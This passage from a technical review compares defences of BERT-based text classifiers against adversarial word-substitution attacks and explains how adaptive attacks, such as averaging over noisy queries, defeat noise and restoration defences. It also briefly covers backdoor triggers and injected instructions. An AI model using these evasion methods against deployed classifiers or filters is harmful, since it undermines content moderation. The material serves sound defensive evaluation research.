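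An undefended classifier can also hide its scores. Hoang and colleagues point out that a system could defeat every score-based attack by returning a fixed value for all inputs. The 84.0% should therefore be compared with the result for an undefended classifier that returns only its label, which would probably do much better than 16.5% under TextFooler.

Hiding the scores from the attack works just as well in a defence that doesn't refill masked words. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) present RSMI, which adds noise inside the classifier and masks words without replacing them. Switching from averaged scores to a majority vote, which hides the scores, raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 22.2 points on AG's News and 20.8 on IMDb. They used averaging in their main experiments because hiding the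 scores would have made the comparison with other defences unfair.

Some attackers don't need the classifier's scores. A label-only attack starts from a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label and moves it back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Other attackers build their texts against a similar classifier of their own and then submit them. MaskPure's 84.0% is little evidence of how it would perform against either kind. An attacker who sees only the winning class can also estimate a graded score by repeating a query and counting how often the label changes, since MaskPure draws new masks each time.

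In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied the same voting rule for groups of image classifiers and proposed attacks designed for it. Gietz and Kalita also conclude that text attacks need to be adapted to handle voting.

### AdvFooler: noise without restoration

AdvFooler, the defence of Hoang and colleagues, shows how much a system can gain by confusing the search alone. It changes no words. Instead, it adds random noise to the classifier's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next:

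z₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ(zₗ + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, νI)

Here hₗ is layer l, zₗ is its input, and ν sets the strength of the noise. The noise usually leaves the label alone but changes the scores that an attack uses to rank words. In one news item, it changed the word ranked most influential from "Airlines" to "Yesterday". An attacker misled this way wastes edits on words that have little effect on the label.

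| BERT | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, undefended | 95.1% | 36.8% | 46.5% |
| AG's News, AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| IMDb, undefended | 92.1% | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| IMDb, AdvFooler | 91.9% | 49.1% | 40.7% |

On IMDb, AdvFooler raises accuracy under the TextFooler attack by 37 points without restoring any words, and it adds less than 3% to the running time. Hoang and colleagues chose ν to keep the drop in clean accuracy within 1%, but they report a drop of 1.5 points for BERT on AG's News.

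An attacker can remove much of this noise by averaging. Let I be the true influence of a word, measured as the fall in the score when the attacker deletes it. With noise in one hidden layer, the attacker instead measures approximately

I′ = I + a·v₁ − b·v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the noise in the two queries, and a and b are the gradients of the score with respect to that layer, with and without the word. The errors average to zero, and their variance is ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). (The published formula omits the squares.) If the attacker repeats the measurement n times and takes the mean, the variance falls by a factor of n. Ten repetitions cut the typical error to about a third.

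Hoang and colleagues tested attacks that average over the noise in this way. The normal limit on queries is 50 times the length of the text:

| AdvFooler, AG's News | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary attack | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Averaged attack, normal query limit | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Averaged attack, ten times the limit | 40.5% | 41.0% |

Under the normal query limit, averaging weakens the attack because the attack runs out of queries. With ten times as many queries, averaging removes about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain. AdvFooler then raises overall accuracy only if at least 26% of inputs are TextFooler attacks, up from 10%. Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical value against their defence. That is reasonable for a service that restricts queries, but not for one that an attacker can query freely or copy.

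On IMDb, the same averaged attacks left accuracy at 38.6% and 41.2%, far above the 9.2% and 11.9% without the defense. Either the noise itself gives some protection on long reviews, or the attacks needed more than ten times the query limit to succeed.

Hoang and colleagues also tried HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose its changes. On AG's News, it cut accuracy to 37.7% against plain BERT and to 60.8% against BERT with AdvFooler's noise. When the attacker instead developed the changes against plain BERT and then submitted the results to AdvFooler, accuracy was only 48.3%. More than half of AdvFooler's 23-point gain had therefore come from disrupting the attacker's search.

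Restoration with random masks or random word choices also disrupts the attacker's search. Li, Song and Qiu suggest that purification gains nothing from more than ten copies because additional copies smooth the scores, which helps the attacker compare substitutes.

Too much randomness helps the attacker. When Hoang and colleagues ran RanMASK with a single masked copy, on a classifier that had not been trained on masked text, accuracy on AG's News was 0% under all three attacks. If a system gets a text wrong on just 1% of queries, an attacker who makes 300 queries has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong label.

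### An attack designed for RMLM

Wang and colleagues tested RMLM, which corrupts a text, rewrites it with BERT and then classifies it, against an attack that they designed with knowledge of those steps. They extended PWWS for the purpose and switched off RMLM's threshold, so that it rejected more inputs and defended more strongly. These are the results with BERT as the classifier:

| | IMDb | AG's News | SST-2 |
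|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ordinary PWWS | 6.7% | 45.1% | 23.0% |
| RMLM, ordinary PWWS | 50.4% | 76.3% | 44.1% |
| RMLM, adaptive attack | 33.4% | 46.4% | 18.7% |
| Queries, ordinary and adaptive | 1,616 and 2,279 | 257 and 380 | 114 and 161 |
| Words altered, ordinary and adaptive | 45% and 84% | 43% and 63% | 28% and 52% |

The adaptive attack removes nearly all of RMLM's 31-point gain on AG's News. On SST-2, RMLM's accuracy under the adaptive attack is about 4 points lower than an undefended classifier's under ordinary PWWS. RMLM keeps most of its gain only on IMDb.

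This version of RMLM lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points on IMDb, 1.8 on AG's News and 9.4 on SST-2. Under the adaptive attack, it therefore raises overall accuracy on IMDb only if more than about 8% of inputs are attacks, and on AG's News only if more than about 59% are. On SST-2, it lowers overall accuracy no matter what share of inputs are attacks.

These comparisons favour the undefended classifier, which faced the milder attack. Wang and colleagues also don't regard the adaptive attack as a complete success, since it needed over 40% more queries and altered far more words. A film review with 84% of its words altered may no longer express the original opinion, and a reader would notice the changes. But the attack was a first attempt by the people who built the defence, and a determined attacker could probably find one that needs fewer queries and alters fewer words.

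### Substitutes that fit the context

BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT's most probable predictions, so a defence that flags improbable words, such as Mask-Defense, is likely to miss them. A restorer that rewrites every word may leave them unchanged for the same reason.

This limit isn't absolute. In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues leave the original word visible while BERT predicts substitutes for it, whereas a defence that masks the position uses only the context, which may contain other altered words. The attack also picks the most damaging of up to 48 candidates, not the most probable. The 48th most probable candidate can't have a probability above 1/48, or about 2%, so some substitutes may still stand out. Random masking also hides plausible substitutes as often as odd ones.

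If the limit matters in practice, restoration should gain less against BERT-Attack than against TextFooler, which takes its synonyms from an embedding table. A defence that doesn't use a masked language model to judge or replace words should show a smaller difference. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the undefended BERT classifier, in points:

| Defence | Replaces words | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
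|---|---|---|---|
| Purification, IMDb, 12 candidates | Yes | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| Purification, AG's News, 12 candidates | Yes | 28.7 | 15.4 |
| RMLM, IMDb | Yes | 52.9 | 31.8 |
| RMLM, AG's News | Yes | 42.0 | 9.3 |
| RMLM, SST-2 | Yes | 30.8 | 2.4 |
| RMLM's restorer with an ordinary classifier, IMDb | Yes | 35.1 | 2.2 |
| RMLM's jointly trained classifier alone, IMDb | No | 31.8 | 33.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% masking, AG's News | No | 17.8 | 14.6 |
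| AdvFooler, IMDb | No | 37.2 | 31.8 |
| AdvFooler, AG's News | No | 13.3 | 6.9 |

The clearest evidence comes from RMLM on IMDb. Adding its restorer to an ordinary classifier gains 35 points against TextFooler but only 2 against BERT-Attack. The jointly trained classifier does equally well against both attacks without the restorer. Training can therefore protect against plausible substitutes even when restoration adds little.

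Other results fit this explanation less well. AdvFooler doesn't restore words, yet on AG's News it also gains only half as much against BERT-Attack, so the difference there must have another cause. Purification loses little of its advantage on IMDb, perhaps because random masking doesn't depend on finding the substitutes. RMLM's restorer gains only 9 points on IMDb against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a dictionary, so plausibility can't be the only thing that makes an attack hard to undo.

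### What a fair test requires

These results suggest five requirements for testing a restoration defence:

1. The attack targets the whole system, including the restorer, and its designers know how the system works.
2. The tests include label-only attacks and attacks made on a separate classifier, as well as attacks that use scores.
3. If the defence is random, the attacker averages repeated queries, and the testers raise the number of queries until accuracy stops falling.
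4. The testers classify each final text several times with fresh randomness.
5. The undefended classifier faces the same attack, with the same limits and the same kind of output.

The fourth matters because a wrong label can be due to chance. Moon and colleagues reran RSMI 1,000 times on attack texts it had misclassified. In each run, it labeled most of them correctly. Whether such a text counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's purpose, since a spam message needs to get through only once.

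Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler against a label-only attack, classifying each final text five times and taking the most common label to reduce the effect of chance. Under attack, an undefended BERT classifier had 58.3% accuracy and AdvFooler had 78.8% to 85.7%, depending on the strength of the noise. But the attack did not allow for noise in the labels it received, so near the decision boundary a noisy label could lead it to move too far back towards the original and settle on a text that the system usually classifies correctly. An attack that repeated its queries near the boundary would be a harder test.

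Limits on the attacker are also necessary, because an attack that rewrites most of a text may change its true label. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, proposed a common set:

- a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts
- at most 50 candidates per word
- changes to at most 10% of the words on IMDb and 30% on AG's News
- at most 50 queries per word of text

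The adaptive attack on RMLM far exceeds the limits on altered words. A separate problem is that the query limit can make a random defence look stronger than it is, as it did for AdvFooler. Reporting accuracy at several query limits would show how much of the protection depends on a restriction the operator may be unable to enforce.

Research on images gives good reason to require such tests. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that standard attacks made systems that pick one of several models at random look more secure than they were, and that an attack designed for these systems overcame the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe an attack that follows gradients through an image purifier. It lowered accuracy by about 20% on one dataset and 10% on another. The softmax approximation that RMLM uses in training could make a similar attack possible on text.

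Few recent evaluations come close to meeting these requirements. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose survey covers work up to May 2026, found no published gradient-based attack of this kind on either MaskPure or the purifier of Li, Song and Qiu. Researchers still usually test text defences against established attacks. For example, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its training method with others under PWWS, TextFooler and two attacks that use other search methods.

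*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) offers a closer match. It studies four models that answer questions about images. A defence that adds random noise looked effective against attacks transferred from elsewhere, but an attack that averaged over the noise pushed the model's confidence score past the safe limit in every case tested, though the tests didn't cover all four models. The paper also tested five simple image purifiers, but only against attacks that didn't account for them, and it treats those results as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could do.

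## Rewriting whole texts and denoising hidden representations

Filling masked positions leaves the length and word order of a text unchanged. This is a problem when an attacker splits a word, as in an example from Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Retrain, Just Rewrite*, where TextBugger turns "awful" into "aw ful". Replacing each piece with one word can't give back the original sentence. A generative model can repair it, because it reads the whole input x and writes a new text y one token at a time:

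P(y | x) = Π P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

A model that rewrites the whole text generates each new token based on those it has already written, so it can insert, delete and reorder words, and keep related corrections consistent. A masked language model that fills several gaps at once predicts each word without using its predictions for the others.

The drawback is that the model can change any word. If it copied each word correctly 99.9% of the time, it would alter about 2% of clean 19-word sentences and 19% of clean 215-word reviews. Some of those changes would affect a name, a number or a "not".

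### ATINTER

Gupta and colleagues built a rewriter called ATINTER from T5, a Google model that takes text as input and generates text as output. They attacked every training text with TextFooler and kept the intermediate versions as well as the final one. One original was "an already thin story boils down to surviving invaders seeking an existent anti-virus". Changing "thin" to "lean" cut the probability of the correct label, negative, from 70% to 55%, and then changing "boils" to "boiled" flipped the predicted label. ATINTER is trained to turn both altered versions back into the original. It is also trained on clean texts paired with themselves, so that it learns to leave clean text unchanged.

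In the tests, the classifier was BERT, and the attacker could query the defended system without limit. Gupta and colleagues report 100% minus the attack success rate, so the accuracy under attack in the table is their figure multiplied by clean accuracy.

| | SST-2: undefended | SST-2: ATINTER | AG's News: undefended | AG's News: ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.4% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
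| TextFooler | 4.4% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 69.1% |
| PWWS | 12.4% | 21.1% | 41.0% | 60.5% |
| TextBugger | 28.9% | 37.3% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 17.2% | 23.3% | 36.9% | 47.1% |
| BAE | 31.3% | 31.5% | 80.5% | 82.7% |

With ATINTER, the classifier labels four fewer of the 872 clean SST-2 sentences correctly. ATINTER improves accuracy most against TextFooler, the attack it was trained on, and barely improves it on SST-2 against BAE, whose substitutes come from a masked language model. Learning to rewrite therefore doesn't remove the difficulty restorers have with such substitutes.

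A larger rewriter helps a great deal under attack and makes little difference on clean text:

| T5 rewriter (SST-2) | Parameters | Clean | Mean of five attacks | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Small | 60 million | 92.4% | 20.2% | 16.2% |
| Base (used above) | 220 million | 92.0% | 27.0% | 23.3% |
| Large | 770 million | 92.4% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| 3B | 3 billion | 92.1% | 42.3% | 50.5% |

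The smallest version, about half the size of BERT, is barely worth using. The largest triples accuracy under DeepWordBug even though it was not trained on letter-level attacks, perhaps because it already encoded more about English spelling before that training.

ATINTER also works for classifiers it did not train with. The SST-2 version raised RoBERTa's score under TextFooler (again 100% minus attack success rate) from 5.0% to 25.1% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. On AG's News, the same rewriter raised BERT's score from 18.2% to 30.8%, a far smaller gain than a rewriter trained on news achieved, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the score only from 1.1% to 2.8%.

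### Text laundering

ATINTER needs attacked texts for training. Jiang, Shi and colleagues, in *Text Laundering*, instead ask ChatGPT to paraphrase every input, on the theory that a paraphrase keeps the meaning and loses the attacker's choice of words. Since some organisations can't send private text to an outside company, they also train GPT-2, a much smaller model, to imitate ChatGPT:

1. They collected 10,000 sentences from the internet, covering statements, questions, commands, exclamations and fragments.
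2. ChatGPT paraphrased each one.
3. GPT-2 trained to give high probability to each token of ChatGPT's paraphrase, given the original sentence and the tokens before it.

This transfer of skill from a large model to a small one is called distillation. None of the training sentences had been attacked. These are the results for BERT, apparently from static tests:

| | SST-2: clean | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | AG's News: clean | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
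|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.4% | 4.5% | 16.7% | 94.2% | 19.9% | 37.4% |
| ATINTER | 92.0% | 22.7% | 35.6% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| ChatGPT | 91.9% | 77.2% | 85.3% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-2 student | 88.0% | 62.3% | 67.1% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 75.7% |

Jiang and colleagues say that accuracy on clean text falls by less than one point, but their results with ChatGPT range from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 4.3 across two classifiers and three datasets. The ChatGPT percentages are consistent with samples of just under 200 texts, which would give each a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these changes could be chance. GPT-2 lowered clean accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 8.8 points.

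They suggest that style is one cause. The paraphrases tend to be formal, which makes an informal review less like the text the classifier was trained on. ChatGPT also refused to paraphrase some inputs, which is a serious problem for a filter that must process offensive messages.

### Voting over several rewrites

*Reformulation is All You Need* extends this approach by using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to paraphrase the input, summarise it, and translate it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label becomes the prediction. Three GPT-2 models, each trained on 10,000 of GPT-4o's outputs for one of these tasks, serve as a local substitute.

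| | SST-2, BERT: clean | TextFooler | PWWS | AG's News, RoBERTa: clean | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.7% | 4.7% | 12.3% | 94.6% | 17.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o, three rewrites | 92.1% | 79.1% | 82.0% | 92.4% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| GPT-2, three rewrites | 88.8% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 88.8% | 82.0% | 86.3% |

The paper presents the higher clean accuracy on SST-2 as an improvement. All these percentages are consistent with a sample of 277 texts, so the improvement is one more text classified correctly, and the loss on AG's News is six fewer. The GPT-2 models lose eight and sixteen texts.

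Both papers used static tests, and the large lead they report over ATINTER may not come from a fair comparison. ATINTER's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was 22.7% in one paper and 24.2% in the other, close to the 22.1% it reached when the attacker could query the whole system, although a static attack should be easier to defend against. Neither paper tested an attacker who searches for text that defeats the paraphraser, or one who puts instructions to the paraphraser in the text.

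The prompts can damage clean text. The paraphrasing prompt asks GPT-4o to make sentences "more neutral and standard in tone", which is risky when the classifier's task is to detect enthusiasm or contempt. In *ExplainableGuard* (2025), a language model cleans the input and explains its edits. It deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a text because the word contradicted the rest, though people do write mixed reviews. It also treated "gaol" as a deliberate misspelling of "goal", but "gaol" is a British spelling of "jail", so the same correction would change the meaning of a news item about prisons. The explanations would at least let a person spot such errors.

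Rewriting can also remove features that don't depend on any single word, such as style. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger controls the classifier's output. When the trigger was a poetic style, GPT-4o's rewrites cut the attack's success rate on SST-2 from 78.7% to 23.5%. With ONION, a defence that deletes improbable words, the success rate was 82.0%.

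### Language models that fill gaps

A large language model can also restore text without rewriting all of it. In Ji and colleagues' SelfDenoise, Alpaca fills in randomly masked words, so the unmasked words should stay the same. Under the TextBugger attack, which queried the defended system, filling in the masks raised accuracy from 53.0% to 66.0% on AG's News and from 48.0% to 55.5% on SST-2. Without a defense, accuracy was 50.5% and 45.0%, respectively. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposes instructing a language model to purify the text without masking any words.

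Alpaca, ChatGPT and GPT-4o date from 2022 to 2024, and current models would probably repair more. A word like "gaol" would still be ambiguous to a stronger model, though.

Masked diffusion language models look well suited to restoration because they fill in a masked text over several steps, use context on both sides as BERT does, and can write whole passages. But the survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed lists no defence that uses such a model to restore text for a classifier. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closest, though it cleans the model rather than the input. It masks parts of an image's representation, has a compromised model generate answers without them, and retrains the model on those answers.

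### DiffuseDef: denoising hidden states

A defence can avoid bad replacements by leaving the words unchanged and correcting the vectors the classifier computes from them. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a small diffusion model trained to remove noise step by step.

They first give the classifier adversarial training, then freeze it. Let h be the matrix of vectors that its encoder produces for a clean text. Training adds random noise ε of varying strength:

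hₜ = √ᾱₜ · h + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t is the number of noise steps, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 as t grows. A single transformer layer learns to predict ε from hₜ and t, by minimising the squared error. To classify a text, DiffuseDef then takes these steps:

1. It computes h and makes ten copies, each with one step of noise. With the published settings, this noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01.
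2. It runs five denoising steps on each copy. At each step, the layer predicts the noise, and DiffuseDef subtracts a scaled version of the prediction.
3. It averages the ten results and passes the average to the output layer.

DiffuseDef thus removes more noise than it added, on the assumption that an attack looks like noise in h.

DiffuseDef, applied to a BERT classifier adversarially trained with FreeLB++, raised accuracy on AG's News under the TextFooler attack from 54.7% to 84.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 94.8%. Accuracy under attack was 64.2% without the averaging, 57.1% without the denoising, and 80.3% without the adversarial training.

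The choice of starting classifier can lower clean accuracy more than the denoising does. On IMDb, clean accuracy was 93.3% for ordinary BERT, 90.9% for RSMI alone, and 90.2% for RSMI with denoising.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from repair. DiffuseDef reduced the average distance between the hidden states of clean and attacked texts by only 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66. It also made individual words look less influential, and TextFooler needed about twice as many queries. Disrupting the attacker's search may therefore explain much of the result, as it does for AdvFooler. Attacks that use the classifier's gradients were more effective. SemAttack, for example, cut accuracy on IMDb to 28.2%, compared with 82.1% under TextFooler, though accuracy with FreeLB++ alone fell to 3.4%. The tests did not include an attacker who averages repeated queries.

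### PURE: removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, use simpler mathematics. Their method, PURE, starts from the matrix X of final-layer vectors, with one row per token. It finds v₁, the direction of unit length along which the rows are largest overall, and subtracts each row's component in that direction:

X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

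If a text had two tokens with vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), v₁ would be (1, 0), and the result would be (0, 1) and (0, −1), which keeps the difference between the tokens without the large part they share. PURE then combines the rows with a self-attention step that has no trainable parameters, averages them and classifies the result. The classifier trains normally with this step in place and needs no attacked texts.

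Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue that attacks exploit the dominant direction, and that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots. They accept a small loss of accuracy on clean text because that direction also contains some useful information. With BERT on six datasets, the loss ranged from zero to 3.5 points. On SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4% under TextFooler and from 13.8% to 36.0% under PWWS. At those rates, PURE's gains on attacked inputs offset its losses on clean ones when about 5% of inputs are TextFooler attacks.

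Removing directions from hidden representations helps newer models much less. With Qwen2.5, a generative model, removing one direction lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 2.0 points, raised accuracy under TextFooler by 3.4 and gave no gain under PWWS. Removing three directions raised accuracy under the three attacks by 5 to 7.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3. Removing five lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points, with little further gain under attack.

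### Comparison with masked language models

Li, Zhou and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of a BERT restorer, a rewriter and a hidden-state denoiser. They ran the same attacks on each defended BERT classifier:

| | AG's News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDb: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.4% | 10.2% | 27.1% | 93.3% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
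| RMLM | 94.3% | 45.6% | 54.1% | 93.6% | 48.8% | 47.1% |
| ATINTER | 94.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 39.0% |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 94.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 94.4% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

No method here noticeably reduces performance on clean text. ATINTER beats RMLM on short news items but loses to it on long reviews, where a rewriter has far more text to reproduce. ATINTER's scores under attack are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 texts instead of the stated 1,000. Even so, the gaps under TextFooler are too large to be due to chance.

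A looser comparison is possible for TextBugger on SST-2. The tests of BERT-Defense and UMPS by Ge and colleagues used this dataset and attack with a BERT classifier, and the undefended accuracy was 27% to 29% in all three papers. All the tests appear to be static.

| Restorer | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Defense | 2.8 | 81.8% |
| UMPS | 0.5 | 83.1% |
| ChatGPT, one paraphrase | 0.6 | 87.2% |
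| GPT-4o, three rewrites | −0.4 | 88.8% |
| GPT-2, one paraphrase | 4.4 | 72.8% |
| GPT-2, three rewrites | 2.9 | 80.1% |

Large models lead by a few points, while distilled models do worse than the masked-model methods under attack and mostly lose more accuracy on clean text. An operator who must process short reviews locally therefore has little reason to prefer a distilled GPT-2 to a restorer built on BERT or RoBERTa.

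Small masked models are also likely to be more efficient to run, but only if they make few copies of each text. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of BERT. Li, Zhou and colleagues count 46 billion operations for BERT to process a 256-token text and 267 billion for DiffuseDef, or 96 billion with one denoising step, which protected almost as well. At 46 billion operations per pass, RMLM's three passes would take about 140 billion, and MaskPure's 22 would take about 1,000 billion.

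A method that edits a few words is safer than one that regenerates the whole text when exact wording matters, as with names, reference codes or text that people will read afterwards. This is inferred from how the methods work, because the papers on ATINTER, text laundering and reformulation report classification scores and don't measure how well the methods preserve the original meaning.

Several other comparisons are missing. Gupta and colleagues tried to include DISP but could not get its code to run. No one has compared large language models with masked-model restorers in a test where the attacker queries the defended system. PURE's results can't be compared with RMLM's either, even though both papers used BERT, SST-2 and TextFooler. Flooding-X kept 32.7% accuracy in RMLM's tests but 4.1% in PURE's, so the attack settings must have differed greatly.
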